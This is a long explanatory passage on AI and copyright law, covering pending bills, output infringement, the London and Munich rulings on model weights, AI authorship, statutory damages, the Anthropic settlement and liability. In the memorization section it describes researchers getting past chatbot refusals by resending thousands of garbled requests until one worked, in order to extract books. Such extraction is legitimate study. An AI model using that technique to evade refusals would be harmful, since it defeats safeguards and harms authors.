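Samuelson also warns that a licensing mandate could become a barrier to entry, which established companies would welcome. A large fixed fee would keep small developers out. A percentage of revenue mostly would not, if developers earning little owed only a small payment, as small cable systems do under the section 111 license. With a percentage, though, a company that sells advertising, office software and a chatbot together can argue about which revenue comes from the model.

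Copyright owners also have reason to worry that a compulsory license would set the price too low. Congress left the piano roll royalty at two cents for almost seventy years. A publisher that can get $5,000 a book in a private deal would lose a lot of money by taking a share of a pool instead, so the largest owners oppose a compulsory license even though many smaller ones might gain. Developers who expect to win on fair use have no reason to accept a levy either. Samuelson doubts that Congress could pass a compulsory license even if someone found an economically sound one.

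### Bills in Congress

None of the main bills before Congress would create such a license, and two of them deal with disclosure instead. The TRAIN Act, which senators reintroduced in July 2025, would let copyright owners subpoena a developer's training records if they suspected in good faith that the developer had used their work. If the developer refused, a court would presume that it had copied the work. The CLEAR Act, introduced in February 2026, would require developers to file a notice with the Copyright Office describing the copyrighted works in their training data. Both bills would make lawsuits easier to bring, but judges would still have to decide whether the copying was fair use.

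A third bill, the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, would come close to settling the matter by effectively giving every owner a veto. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in July 2025. It would let people sue a company that trained AI on their copyrighted works or personal data without their express prior consent.

The White House, by contrast, recommended in March 2026 that Congress leave fair use to the courts. It was open to a statute letting copyright owners bargain with developers as a group without breaking antitrust law, as long as the statute did not say when a developer needs a license. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

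## AI model outputs: infringement and ownership

A royalty scheme or a fair use ruling on training would not settle whether a model's outputs infringe copyright or who owns them. A chatbot's answer can infringe a copyright even if the training was lawful, and an entirely new answer may have no copyright. Courts also disagree about whether a trained model is itself a copy of the works used to train it. In November 2025 a judge in London ruled that one model was not, and a week later a court in Munich ruled that a different model was.

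### When an answer infringes

An American copyright owner has to prove that the defendant copied the work and took protected expression from it. Defendants rarely admit copying, so courts usually infer it from similarities between the works and from access, meaning a reasonable chance to have seen the original. A person who independently writes the same thing does not infringe. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1936 that anyone who composed Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" without knowing it would be its author. The owner must then show substantial similarity, which roughly means that an ordinary audience would recognize the second work as taken from the first. Copyright does not protect ideas, facts or general style. A model's poem does not infringe just for imitating Sylvia Plath's style, but it may well infringe if it repeats a stanza of hers.

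Access to the original is easy to prove once the owner knows what was in the training data. Lack of intent is no defense. In 1976 a judge found that George Harrison had copied the Chiffons' "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord" without realizing it, and held him liable anyway. A developer whose model repeats a song by accident is in a similar position. The user's position is newer, because someone who has never seen the original cannot tell that the answer copies it.

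Film studios have some of the best claims over outputs. Disney and Universal sued the image company Midjourney in Los Angeles in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September. The complaints set film images beside Midjourney's pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and the Minions. Copyright protects a distinctive character as well as the film it appears in, so the studios don't have to match a picture to a particular frame. Midjourney pleaded fair use and pointed to terms of service that make users responsible for what they create. Its fair use argument looks much weaker for a picture of Darth Vader than for training, because Disney sells licenses for such pictures.

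The New York Times attached to its complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft about a hundred examples of GPT-4 continuing a Times article almost word for word when given its opening. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated the model, and people do rarely paste in half an article to get the rest. In April 2025 Judge Stein let the Times pursue a claim that the companies contributed to infringement by their users, because the examples made such infringement plausible.

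Summaries are harder to judge. In the same ruling, Stein dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting over bullet-point summaries of its articles, which differed from the originals in style, tone, length and sentence structure. In October 2025 he let a group of authors pursue a claim over ChatGPT's summary of *A Game of Thrones*, which retold the plot and described the characters. The events in a news story are facts that nobody owns, whereas George R. R. Martin invented his plot and characters. Advocate General Szpunar made a similar distinction in the dolphin case.

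Stein's two rulings decided only whether the claims could proceed. Both fit the law, but they protect authors roughly where authors least need protection. Many readers probably read a short news summary instead of the article, but hardly anyone reads a summary instead of a long fantasy novel.

Programmers made a different claim against GitHub, arguing that its code-writing assistant, Copilot, reproduced their work without their names and license terms. They said this violated section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids removing such information. *AI Copyright Litigation Update* (Contreras, 2026) reports that the trial judge rejected the claim in 2024 because the snippets were not identical to the original programs. On September 16, 2026, the Ninth Circuit refused to read the section broadly. *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026)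 welcomed the result on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns against broad copyright claims. Owners of code therefore have to rely mainly on ordinary infringement claims, but short functional snippets often contain little protected expression.

### How much text a model can repeat

A model is most likely to memorize and repeat a passage that appeared many times in its training data, because training repeatedly pushed its weights toward the same words. Song lyrics, famous speeches and the most popular novels are all over the web, while an obscure novel might appear only once.

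Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues measured the effect in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), using four commercial models of 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. If it refused, they sent thousands of slightly garbled versions of the request, with odd capitals or scrambled letters, until one got through. They then asked for more, over and over, until the model stopped cooperating or the book ended. Their score was the share of the book that came back in long, nearly word-for-word passages. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the results were:

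| Model | Needed garbled requests | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | yes | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | no | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | yes, about 20 times as many | 4.0% |

The table is not a fair ranking because the researchers used different settings for each model. All four models have newer successors. *Harry Potter* is also close to a worst case for memorization. In 2025 some of the same researchers had tested models whose weights anyone can download. Even the largest had not memorized most books, although Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few almost completely. This fits the evidence in *Kadrey*, where prompts designed to extract the authors' books recovered only small fragments.

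OpenAI's evidence that verbatim answers are very rare in real chats is consistent with a model being able to recite a novel, because almost nobody asks it to. The frequency of recitation matters for market harm, since a novelist loses few sales to readers who would have to trick a chatbot into reciting a book. The legal status of the model itself depends more on whether it can recite the book at all. A filter that blocks recitation protects the author's sales but doesn't change the weights.

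### London and Munich

In its London case against Stability AI, Getty Images dropped its claims over both training and outputs. According to the law firm Wiggin (2025), one reason was that Stability AI had blocked the prompts that produced the examples. Getty kept a claim about the model's weights. British law makes it an infringement to import or distribute an "infringing copy", and an imported article counts as one if making it in Britain would have infringed. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it had involved copying millions of Getty's pictures.

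Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed with Getty that an "article" can be electronic, because otherwise authors would have no protection against the sale of electronic copies. But she held that an infringing copy has to contain a copy at some point, and the model's weights had changed in response to the training pictures but had never stored them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Getty Fails In The UK Courts In Its (Secondary) Copyright Infringement Claims* (2025) reprints a passage in which she contrasted the weights with a memory chip that was an infringing copy for the short time it held a copied game. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim, over early versions of the model that put Getty's watermarks on some of the pictures they generated.

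A week later the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI. GEMA, the German counterpart of ASCAP, had sued over nine song lyrics, among them Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". According to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT plain questions, such as what a song's chorus or first verse was. In some tests they used custom versions of the chatbot set up as experts on song lyrics, and they switched off web search so that any words had to come from the model. The chatbot returned the lyrics with some changes.

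The court rejected OpenAI's objection that its model only strings together likely words and does not always give the same answer. It reasoned that the model had to contain the lyrics, because they had been in the training data and came back in response to simple questions. It did not matter that nobody could find a separate file with the song in it, or that the lyrics existed only as values spread across the weights. The court also held that Europe's exception for text and data mining covers assembling and converting the training texts, but not a model that ends up reproducing them (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*).

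The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics, both in the model and in its answers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It ordered the company to disclose its revenue from the lyrics and pay damages. It held OpenAI responsible for the answers, although it accepted that a user who deliberately provokes a copy might be responsible instead.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Getty had accepted that the weights did not store its pictures, so Smith did not have to decide what would follow if they did. GEMA, by contrast, presented lyrics that the model had output. Smith was also interpreting a rule about dealing in infringing articles, while the Munich judges were applying the basic right of reproduction, which covers indirect and partial copies. A British songwriter who could get a complete lyric out of a model might well win under Smith's test.

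They disagree, however, about what weights are. Smith called them the product of learned patterns and features, whereas the Munich judges considered a pattern that reproduces a song to be a copy of it. The same court went further on July 31, 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American AI music company. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), published by a branch of Britain's journalists' union, the court compared the model with a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still counts as a copy. It also applied American law to the training, which took place in the United States, and found no fair use. Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by getting around the site's download restrictions. The court forbade outputs that closely imitate the six songs in the case, and Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, reported that Suno owes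 damages.

The MP3 comparison fits songs the model can reproduce but not most of the training data, because an MP3 player can play every file on it, while a model can return only a small fraction of what it processed. A sensible reading is that a model is a copy of only the works it has memorized. Each owner would then have to prove that the model memorized a particular work, which would favor owners of famous works.

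Neither November ruling is final. In December 2025, the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), and Smith accepted that reasonable lawyers could differ on a point no court had considered before. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. OpenAI appealed the Munich ruling to the city's higher court in early December 2025, the law firm MME (2026) reports, and the case could end up at the EU Court of Justice.

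American judges have barely reached the question of whether a model is itself an infringing copy. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a federal judge in San Francisco allowed artists to argue in 2024 that Stable Diffusion is one. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026) expected motions that could decide the case during 2026. A ruling for the artists would matter most to developers who publish their models' weights.

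### Piano rolls and small antennas

OpenAI's argument in Munich, that a model holds only probabilities, resembles the one that won the piano roll case for the Apollo Company in 1908. The US Copyright Act of 1976 replaced the rule in that case with a broader definition of a copy, and German law also covers works that people can perceive only indirectly, so OpenAI's argument is weak for works that a model has memorized.

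The comparison with piano rolls goes no further. A piano roll held one song, and every player piano played it the same way. A model asked for a song may return it perfectly, return it with mistakes or make up a different one, depending on the prompt and on chance. An expert could also point to the hole for each note in a roll, but no one can point to the weights that hold "Atemlos". A court would need to decide how often, and how accurately, a model must reproduce a work before the work counts as fixed in the weights, because the 1976 definition sets no threshold.

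*Aereo* is more useful for outputs. The Supreme Court focused on what Aereo's customers received, which was television, rather than on the thousands of tiny antennas that delivered it. According to Mass Law Blog's *Is Embedding Someone Else’s Image Copyright Infringement?*, a federal judge in Texas took the case in 2025 to mean that a technical difference users can't see should not decide liability when their experience is the same. On that approach, a reader who asks a chatbot for an article and gets it has received a copy, whether the software fetched the text from a website or generated it from the model's weights.

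Developers can use the same reasoning, because a court that looks only at what the user receives would find no copy of a novel in a chatbot's holiday plan, even if the chatbot was trained on novels. *Aereo* is also a narrow precedent, about public performance by services that resemble cable television. Aereo's customers all used it to watch copyrighted programs, whereas verbatim text is a rare and usually unwanted result of using a chatbot.

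### Outputs without an author

An AI output may have no owner even if it copies no one's work. American law gives copyright to authors, and courts have long taken "authors" to mean human beings. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a photograph of Oscar Wilde, even though a camera had made the image, because the photographer had posed him and arranged the costume, background and light. Judges have since rejected copyright claims for selfies taken by a monkey and for a book supposedly dictated by spirits, except for the human arrangement of the book.

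The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested the rule by applying to register a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, with his program, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025. The court relied mostly on other parts of the Copyright Act, under which copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, passes to the author's surviving spouse and children, and is transferred by a signed document. None of this makes sense for a machine, and where the act mentions machines it treats them as tools. Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and operated the program, but he raised the point too late. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*.

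*Thaler* was the easy case because its applicant insisted that no human had contributed. Most people who use these tools contribute something, usually a prompt. In the second part of its AI report, published in January 2025, the Copyright Office compared them to someone who commissions a painting and isn't its author, even after describing it in detail. It reasoned that a prompt conveys ideas and the software determines how they are expressed. In its example, a long prompt described a photograph of a cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the newspaper. The prompt did not specify the cat's breed or the robe's pattern, and the image included a human hand that the prompt had not mentioned. The office said that repeating a prompt doesn't make the user an author either, because each result is still left to chance. It left room for a different answer if tools come to give users more control.

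Jason Allen is challenging this view in a federal court in Colorado. His picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, made with Midjourney, won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022, and the Copyright Office has repeatedly refused to register it. Allen says he refined it through more than 600 prompts and compares his choices to a photographer's. According to Cleary Gottlieb, the parties were due in early 2026 to finish their arguments for a ruling without trial.

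Allen's six hundred prompts may show that he steadily shaped the picture, or that he couldn't get Midjourney to produce what he wanted. But a tourist who presses a button once owns the copyright in the snapshot, with far less thought than Allen gave his picture. The Copyright Office can reply that the tourist at least chose the scene and the camera recorded what was there, while Midjourney generated the figures and their costumes. That difference is real, but it is hard to see why it should count for so much when so little effort is enough for the snapshot.

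People can own the copyright in what they add to AI output. In 2023 the US Copyright Office registered the text and arrangement of a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, but not its individual Midjourney images. In January 2025 it registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image whose maker had selected and combined many AI-generated pieces. The protection covers only that selection and arrangement, so a rival could probably reuse the individual pieces.

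A company's terms of service can promise the user whatever rights the company has, but they cannot create a copyright. If an AI-generated picture has none, a stranger who copies it has broken no contract and has not infringed the user's rights. A picture of Darth Vader could infringe Disney's copyright even though the prompter has no copyright in it. The lack of protection also gives film studios and publishers a reason to keep people involved, because a competitor could copy an entirely AI-made film on the day it came out.

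Other countries draw the line differently. British law has protected computer-generated works without a human author since 1988 and treats whoever made the arrangements for the work as its author. In 2023 a Beijing court protected a picture made with Stable Diffusion because the user's prompts and settings reflected his own choices. German law is closer to the American position, and *Songtext geschützt trotz KI* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a dispute that shows how much can depend on proof. A woman wrote a lyric about her life in April 2025, and her partner used Suno to produce the music. She sued after a singer released two versions of a song containing much of the text. The singer argued that AI had written the words, which would have left them free for anyone to use. The woman had a dated first draft and a revised version, and the Frankfurt appeal court protected the lyric.

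## Liability for AI companies: who pays and how much

A copyright owner who proves that a model's training or output was infringing still has to establish how much the infringer owes. The ordinary measure is the owner's loss plus any profit the infringer made from the copying. For AI, both are small or hard to trace. Developers have offered $1 or less for a photograph, and nobody can say what share of a chatbot's revenue came from one newspaper article. American law also has a second measure, which does not depend on the actual loss and accounts for most of the money at stake in these disputes.

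### Statutory damages

Under that second measure, statutory damages, a court awards a sum for each infringed work. The sum ranges from $750 to $30,000, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). Willful roughly means that the infringer knew the copying was illegal or didn't care. The number of copies does not change the number of awards, so a developer that copied one novel at every stage of training would owe one award for it.

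Owners qualify for statutory damages only if they registered the work with the Copyright Office before the copying began or within three months of publication. Big publishers usually register, but many bloggers, photographers and foreign authors don't. A photographer who registered a picture in time can claim at least $750, while one who did not might recover only the dollar a developer would have paid for a license. This helps explain why some plaintiffs relied on section 1202, which bans removing authors' names and license terms. It allows damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation and does not require registration.

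The statute also counts all the parts of a compilation as one work. Someone who copies an anthology of forty stories owes one award, even if forty people wrote them. Courts disagree about when this rule applies. Some ask whether each part has economic value of its own. The Second Circuit, whose rulings bind Judge Stein in the OpenAI case, asks whether the owner published the parts separately or together, and newspapers publish the same article both ways.

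### The Anthropic settlement

Anthropic faced statutory damages because Judge Alsup had held that its library of pirated books was not fair use. He had also let the authors sue on behalf of other owners in the same position. To be covered, a book needed a timely registration and either an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number. The lawyers removed duplicates and books that did not qualify from the seven million downloads, leaving 482,460 works.

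Damages for the works in the class action against Anthropic would have been $362 million at the minimum rate and $72 billion at the maximum rate for willful infringement. The two sides agreed to settle for $1.5 billion in August 2025, while Anthropic was asking the Ninth Circuit to reverse the class certification. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement on July 20, 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026).

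In the settlement, owners of the listed books gave up only their claims over Anthropic's past copying of those books, up to August 25, 2025. They kept any claims about Claude's outputs or Anthropic's later conduct, and owners of unlisted books gave up nothing. Anthropic also has to destroy its pirated copies of the listed books. Several authors wanted the judge to order Anthropic to delete its models too, but she held that this went beyond the settlement. Anthropic had stated that no part of the two pirate collections was in the training data of any commercial model it had released.

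The $3,000 is better understood as a settlement for downloading a book from a pirate site than as a price for training on it. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, describes the payment as a price on the pirated text used to train Claude. That description is misleading if Anthropic's statement is true, and Alsup had also found nothing unlawful about the training.

The judge cut the lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million they requested to about $101.6 million. After these fees and other costs, $1.378 billion remains for owners. They had claimed 440,490 works by April, which comes to $3,127 per work, according to a calculation reprinted in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). This is more than the advertised $3,000 because nobody had claimed the other 42,000 works.

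The first installment, $2,203.56 per work, was due in the week of November 23, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, and Faisal reported that week that payments had begun to arrive. Anthropic owes a further $450 million plus interest (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15*, 2026), due within 30 days of its stock market listing, which took place in mid-November. Payment is delayed for works whose owners disagree about the split. Two outside groups of lawyers appealed over the fees, and one class member appealed over the size of the payouts and the exclusion of unregistered books.

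Many authors will receive about half of the $3,127, because the default for trade books still under contract is an equal split with the publisher. Writer Beware calculates that Bloomsbury alone could collect about $21 million for 14,087 titles. Other authors get nothing because their publisher never registered the book. Macmillan has promised to pay its own authors what they lost this way, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Eight Italian publishers were among those who unsuccessfully asked the judge to widen the list.

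Owners could also refuse the deal and sue on their own. Only 350 valid requests to leave arrived in time, covering 1,802 works, and about 100 of the authors and publishers who left have since sued Anthropic together. They are giving up roughly $3,000 per work for a chance at $150,000. Before legal costs, suing pays more on average if the chance of winning the maximum is better than one in fifty. But few courts award the maximum, and the most common award in copyright cases is $750.

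### The bill for 10.8 million works

The news publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft assert rights in 10.8 million works and, as Rijo reports, want damages for each article. The multiplication is simple:

| Amount per work | 482,460 books (Anthropic) | 10.8 million works (OpenAI and Microsoft) |
|---|---|---|
| $750, the usual minimum | $362 million | $8.1 billion |
| About $3,000, the settlement rate | $1.5 billion | $32.4 billion |
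| $30,000, the maximum if not willful | $14.5 billion | $324 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum if willful | $72.4 billion | $1.62 trillion |

The last figure is far more than any company's annual revenue, and a court is very unlikely to award it. The publishers would first have to prove that the copying was willful, which is hard while judges disagree about whether training is fair use. Similar legal uncertainty spared the copy shop owner in Ann Arbor a finding of willfulness in 1996. A developer that knowingly used pirate sites has a weaker excuse.

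The Constitution also sets a vague limit on damages fixed by statute. In 1919 the Supreme Court upheld a $75 penalty against an Arkansas railroad that had overcharged a passenger 66 cents, but said that such damages violate due process if they are wholly disproportionate to the offense. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit applied this limit to a total instead of a single penalty. A jury had found about 1.85 million illegal robocalls, which came to $925 million at the statutory minimum of $500 each, and the appeals court told the trial judge to consider whether that total was unconstitutional. One reason Martínez-Olguín gave for approving the Anthropic settlement was that a multibillion-dollar verdict might not have survived an appeal on the same ground.

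Juries, however, are willing to award large sums. Before the US Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), a jury had awarded record companies $1 billion for 10,017 works, or nearly $100,000 each, against an internet provider whose customers had shared the music. The provider never had to pay, for reasons unrelated to the amount.

The $8.1 billion figure is harder for OpenAI and Microsoft to dismiss, because a court that finds infringement of 10.8 million eligible works has little discretion to go lower. They would do better to dispute the number of works. If a court treated each day's edition as one compilation, and the average edition held 200 articles, the 10.8 million works would become 54,000 and the minimum would drop to $40.5 million. Even the maximum for willful infringement would then be $8.1 billion, the same as the minimum when each article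 counts separately. The publishers reply that they put each article online by itself, which is a strong argument under the Second Circuit's test.

The settlement rate of $3,000 is a poor guide to what these publishers would accept. Anthropic agreed to it after a judge had ruled against the company, and it covered whole books taken from pirate libraries. OpenAI collected many articles from the publishers' own websites, and it may yet win on fair use. The rate is probably best understood as about four times the statutory minimum, paid to avoid a trial that Anthropic seemed likely to lose.

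### Stopping a model or paying for it

Copyright owners ask for more than money. In its 2023 complaint, The New York Times asked the court to order the destruction of every GPT model and training set that incorporated its articles. Section 503 of the Copyright Act lets judges order the destruction of infringing copies and of the items used to reproduce them. That second category once meant printing plates and film negatives, but it arguably includes a model that can reproduce a newspaper article.

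Deleting a model is possible. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete the face recognition software it had developed with its users' pictures. But that was a consumer protection settlement with a small company, and section 503 allows a court to order destruction without requiring it. A large language model is trained on works belonging to millions of owners, most of whom are not in the lawsuit, and many people depend on it. A judge could protect the plaintiffs with much less disruption by ordering the developer to delete the copied articles and filter outputs. Destroying the models in the original complaint would also achieve little now, because OpenAI has replaced them, unless the order also covered their successors.

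An owner who wants to stop the use needs an injunction, and since *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006) no owner gets one automatically. That was a patent case about eBay's fixed-price sales. The Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who has already won must still show four things:

1. it has suffered an injury that cannot be repaired;
2. money would not be adequate compensation;
3. the balance of hardships between the two sides favors an injunction;
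4. an injunction would not harm the public interest.

The Court said this matched its approach to copyright, and the Second Circuit has since applied the decision to copyright cases.

Selling licenses for AI helps publishers argue against fair use, but it weakens their case on the second requirement for an injunction because it suggests that money is adequate compensation. A novelist who has refused every offer has a stronger case for an injunction, but would find it harder to prove market harm under *Texaco*.

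The Times was on the other side of this argument in *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), in which freelance writers objected that newspapers had put their articles into electronic databases without permission. The publishers warned that a ruling against them would leave gaps in the historical record. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg ruled for the writers but replied that an injunction did not have to follow. She suggested that the parties could agree on a system of payment and mentioned music licenses as a model. A later class settlement limited the publishers' payments to $18 million and offered as little as $5 for an article whose author had not registered it.

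Courts have occasionally refused to stop an infringing use and ordered payment instead. In 1988 the Ninth Circuit found that the rerelease of Alfred Hitchcock's film *Rear Window* infringed the copyright in the short story it was based on, but thought an injunction would be unfair because much of the film's value came from the director, the actors and others. The same reasoning applies more strongly to a model trained on millions of works.

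If a court took this route with an AI developer, it could award damages for past copying and set a royalty for future use. Much like the government flying over the Causbys' farm, the developer could then continue without the owners' consent as long as it paid. The Causbys' compensation was much easier to set, because a court could compare the farm's value with and without the bombers, and had to do so only once. A training royalty would need revising whenever the developer released a new model, and it would cover only the owners in the lawsuit, so others could still sue. A royalty between two parties is a smaller step than the compulsory license that the Court of Claims refused to create for photocopying, but dozens of such orders against one developer would amount to much the same thing, without any legislature's approval.

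### When the user infringes

Some infringement starts with the user, who might ask for a picture of a film character and print it on T-shirts for sale. The developer may then be liable for the user's infringement, though the Supreme Court narrowed this secondary liability in *Cox* on March 25, 2026.

Cox Communications provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Record companies hired a firm to detect illegal sharing, and over about two years it sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying the internet addresses involved. Cox warned and suspended subscribers, but it cut off only 32 for infringement, while disconnecting hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A federal appeals court held Cox responsible because it had kept serving people it knew were infringing.

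The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended them to infringe. A copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement, as Grokster did, or that the service has no substantial lawful use, which is the Betamax rule. Knowing about the infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected that earlier cases had left room for other theories of liability, such as aiding and abetting. She thought internet providers would now have little reason to act against repeat infringers.

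A general chatbot has substantial lawful uses, so copyright owners would have to prove that the company encouraged infringement. The Congressional Research Service expects *Cox* to make these suits against AI companies harder to win. *Cox* weakens the New York Times's claim that OpenAI contributed to its users' infringement. Judge Stein let that claim proceed in 2025, partly because OpenAI plausibly knew about the infringement. A company that advertised its image generator with pictures of other people's characters would be at much greater risk of liability.

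*Cox* does not protect a company that does the copying itself. An internet provider only carries files that its customers choose, whereas an AI developer's own software generates the answer. If a user asks for a story and gets three pages of someone's novel, it seems strange to say that the user did the copying. Courts could therefore hold developers directly liable for many outputs without applying *Cox*.

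The decision also did not change vicarious liability, a second kind of secondary liability, which applies when a company profits directly from infringement it could have stopped. Cox avoided this liability too, because its customers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. Chatbot subscriptions are similar, but many developers also charge businesses by the amount of text their software generates, so generating infringing text earns them a little more. Developers can also filter outputs in a way that an internet provider cannot filter traffic.

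Some AI companies have taken on part of their customers' risk through contract terms called indemnities. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued by copyright owners over its Copilot products, and to pay any judgment or settlement, as long as the customer left the built-in filters on. Google and OpenAI announced similar promises that autumn, and Google's covered claims about its training data as well as outputs. These indemnities generally don't cover customers who set out to infringe, supplied the infringing material themselves or altered the output in a way that led to the claim.

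Indemnities mostly protect business customers, because AI companies include them in business contracts and not with free accounts. Midjourney instead stated in its terms that it would seek to recover its losses from a user who knowingly infringed. An indemnity covers only money, so a customer that built an advertising campaign around an infringing picture may still have to withdraw the campaign. Its value also depends on the AI company's ability to pay, which matters little with Microsoft but would have mattered with Ross Intelligence, which shut down during its lawsuit.

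The arrangement makes some economic sense, because the developer, unlike the customer, can improve the filters. It was probably also cheap to offer, since copyright owners have so far preferred to sue developers rather than their customers.

### Harm beyond copyright

Copyright law sets amounts for damages, but most other harm that AI might cause has no set amount. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or an AI agent wipes a company's records, the victim generally has to rely on the law of negligence, product liability or contract. The law could develop as it did for damage on the ground from aircraft crashes. Developers would then pay for harm without proof of fault while the technology is new, and only for carelessness once they had a good safety record.

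The comparison with aircraft is weak, partly because people under a falling plane had nothing to do with flying, while many people harmed by AI will have chosen to use it and accepted its terms. Courts tend to expect such people to take some care of themselves. Unlike damage from a crash, harm from AI also usually depends on somebody's decision. Bad advice does nothing until a person follows it, and a fraudster who uses an AI-generated voice is plainly more to blame than the company that made the software.

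Aviation's safety record also took decades to accumulate, and accidents were easy to count. AI companies release new models every few months, and a good record for one model is only modest evidence that a more capable successor will be safe. Engineering improvements made planes safer, but an AI system that gets better at everything may also get better at causing harm, so the case for strict liability may not fade as it did for aviation.

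One argument for aviation's original rule applies quite well to AI. People harmed by an AI system will often find it as hard to prove carelessness as early crash victims did, since even the developer may not know why the model did what it did. European Union countries have until December 9, 2026, to treat software, including AI, as a product under their liability laws. Makers will then owe compensation for injuries caused by defects, even if nobody was careless, and courts will be able to presume a defect in some cases too technical for the victim to prove. American law is less settled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, under product liability law over the death of her 14-year-old son, but the companies being sued later agreed to settle.

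Neither rule would help much if a disaster caused more damage than the responsible company could pay for. Insurers can estimate the most a plane crash could cost. No insurer could cover the worst nuclear accident, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Reactor operators now buy private insurance and must pay into a shared fund after a serious accident. Their liability is capped at the combined total, roughly $16 billion. This is a closer model than aviation for the worst harm AI could do, although the operators of a few dozen power plants are much easier to identify and charge than everyone who might build or misuse an AI system.
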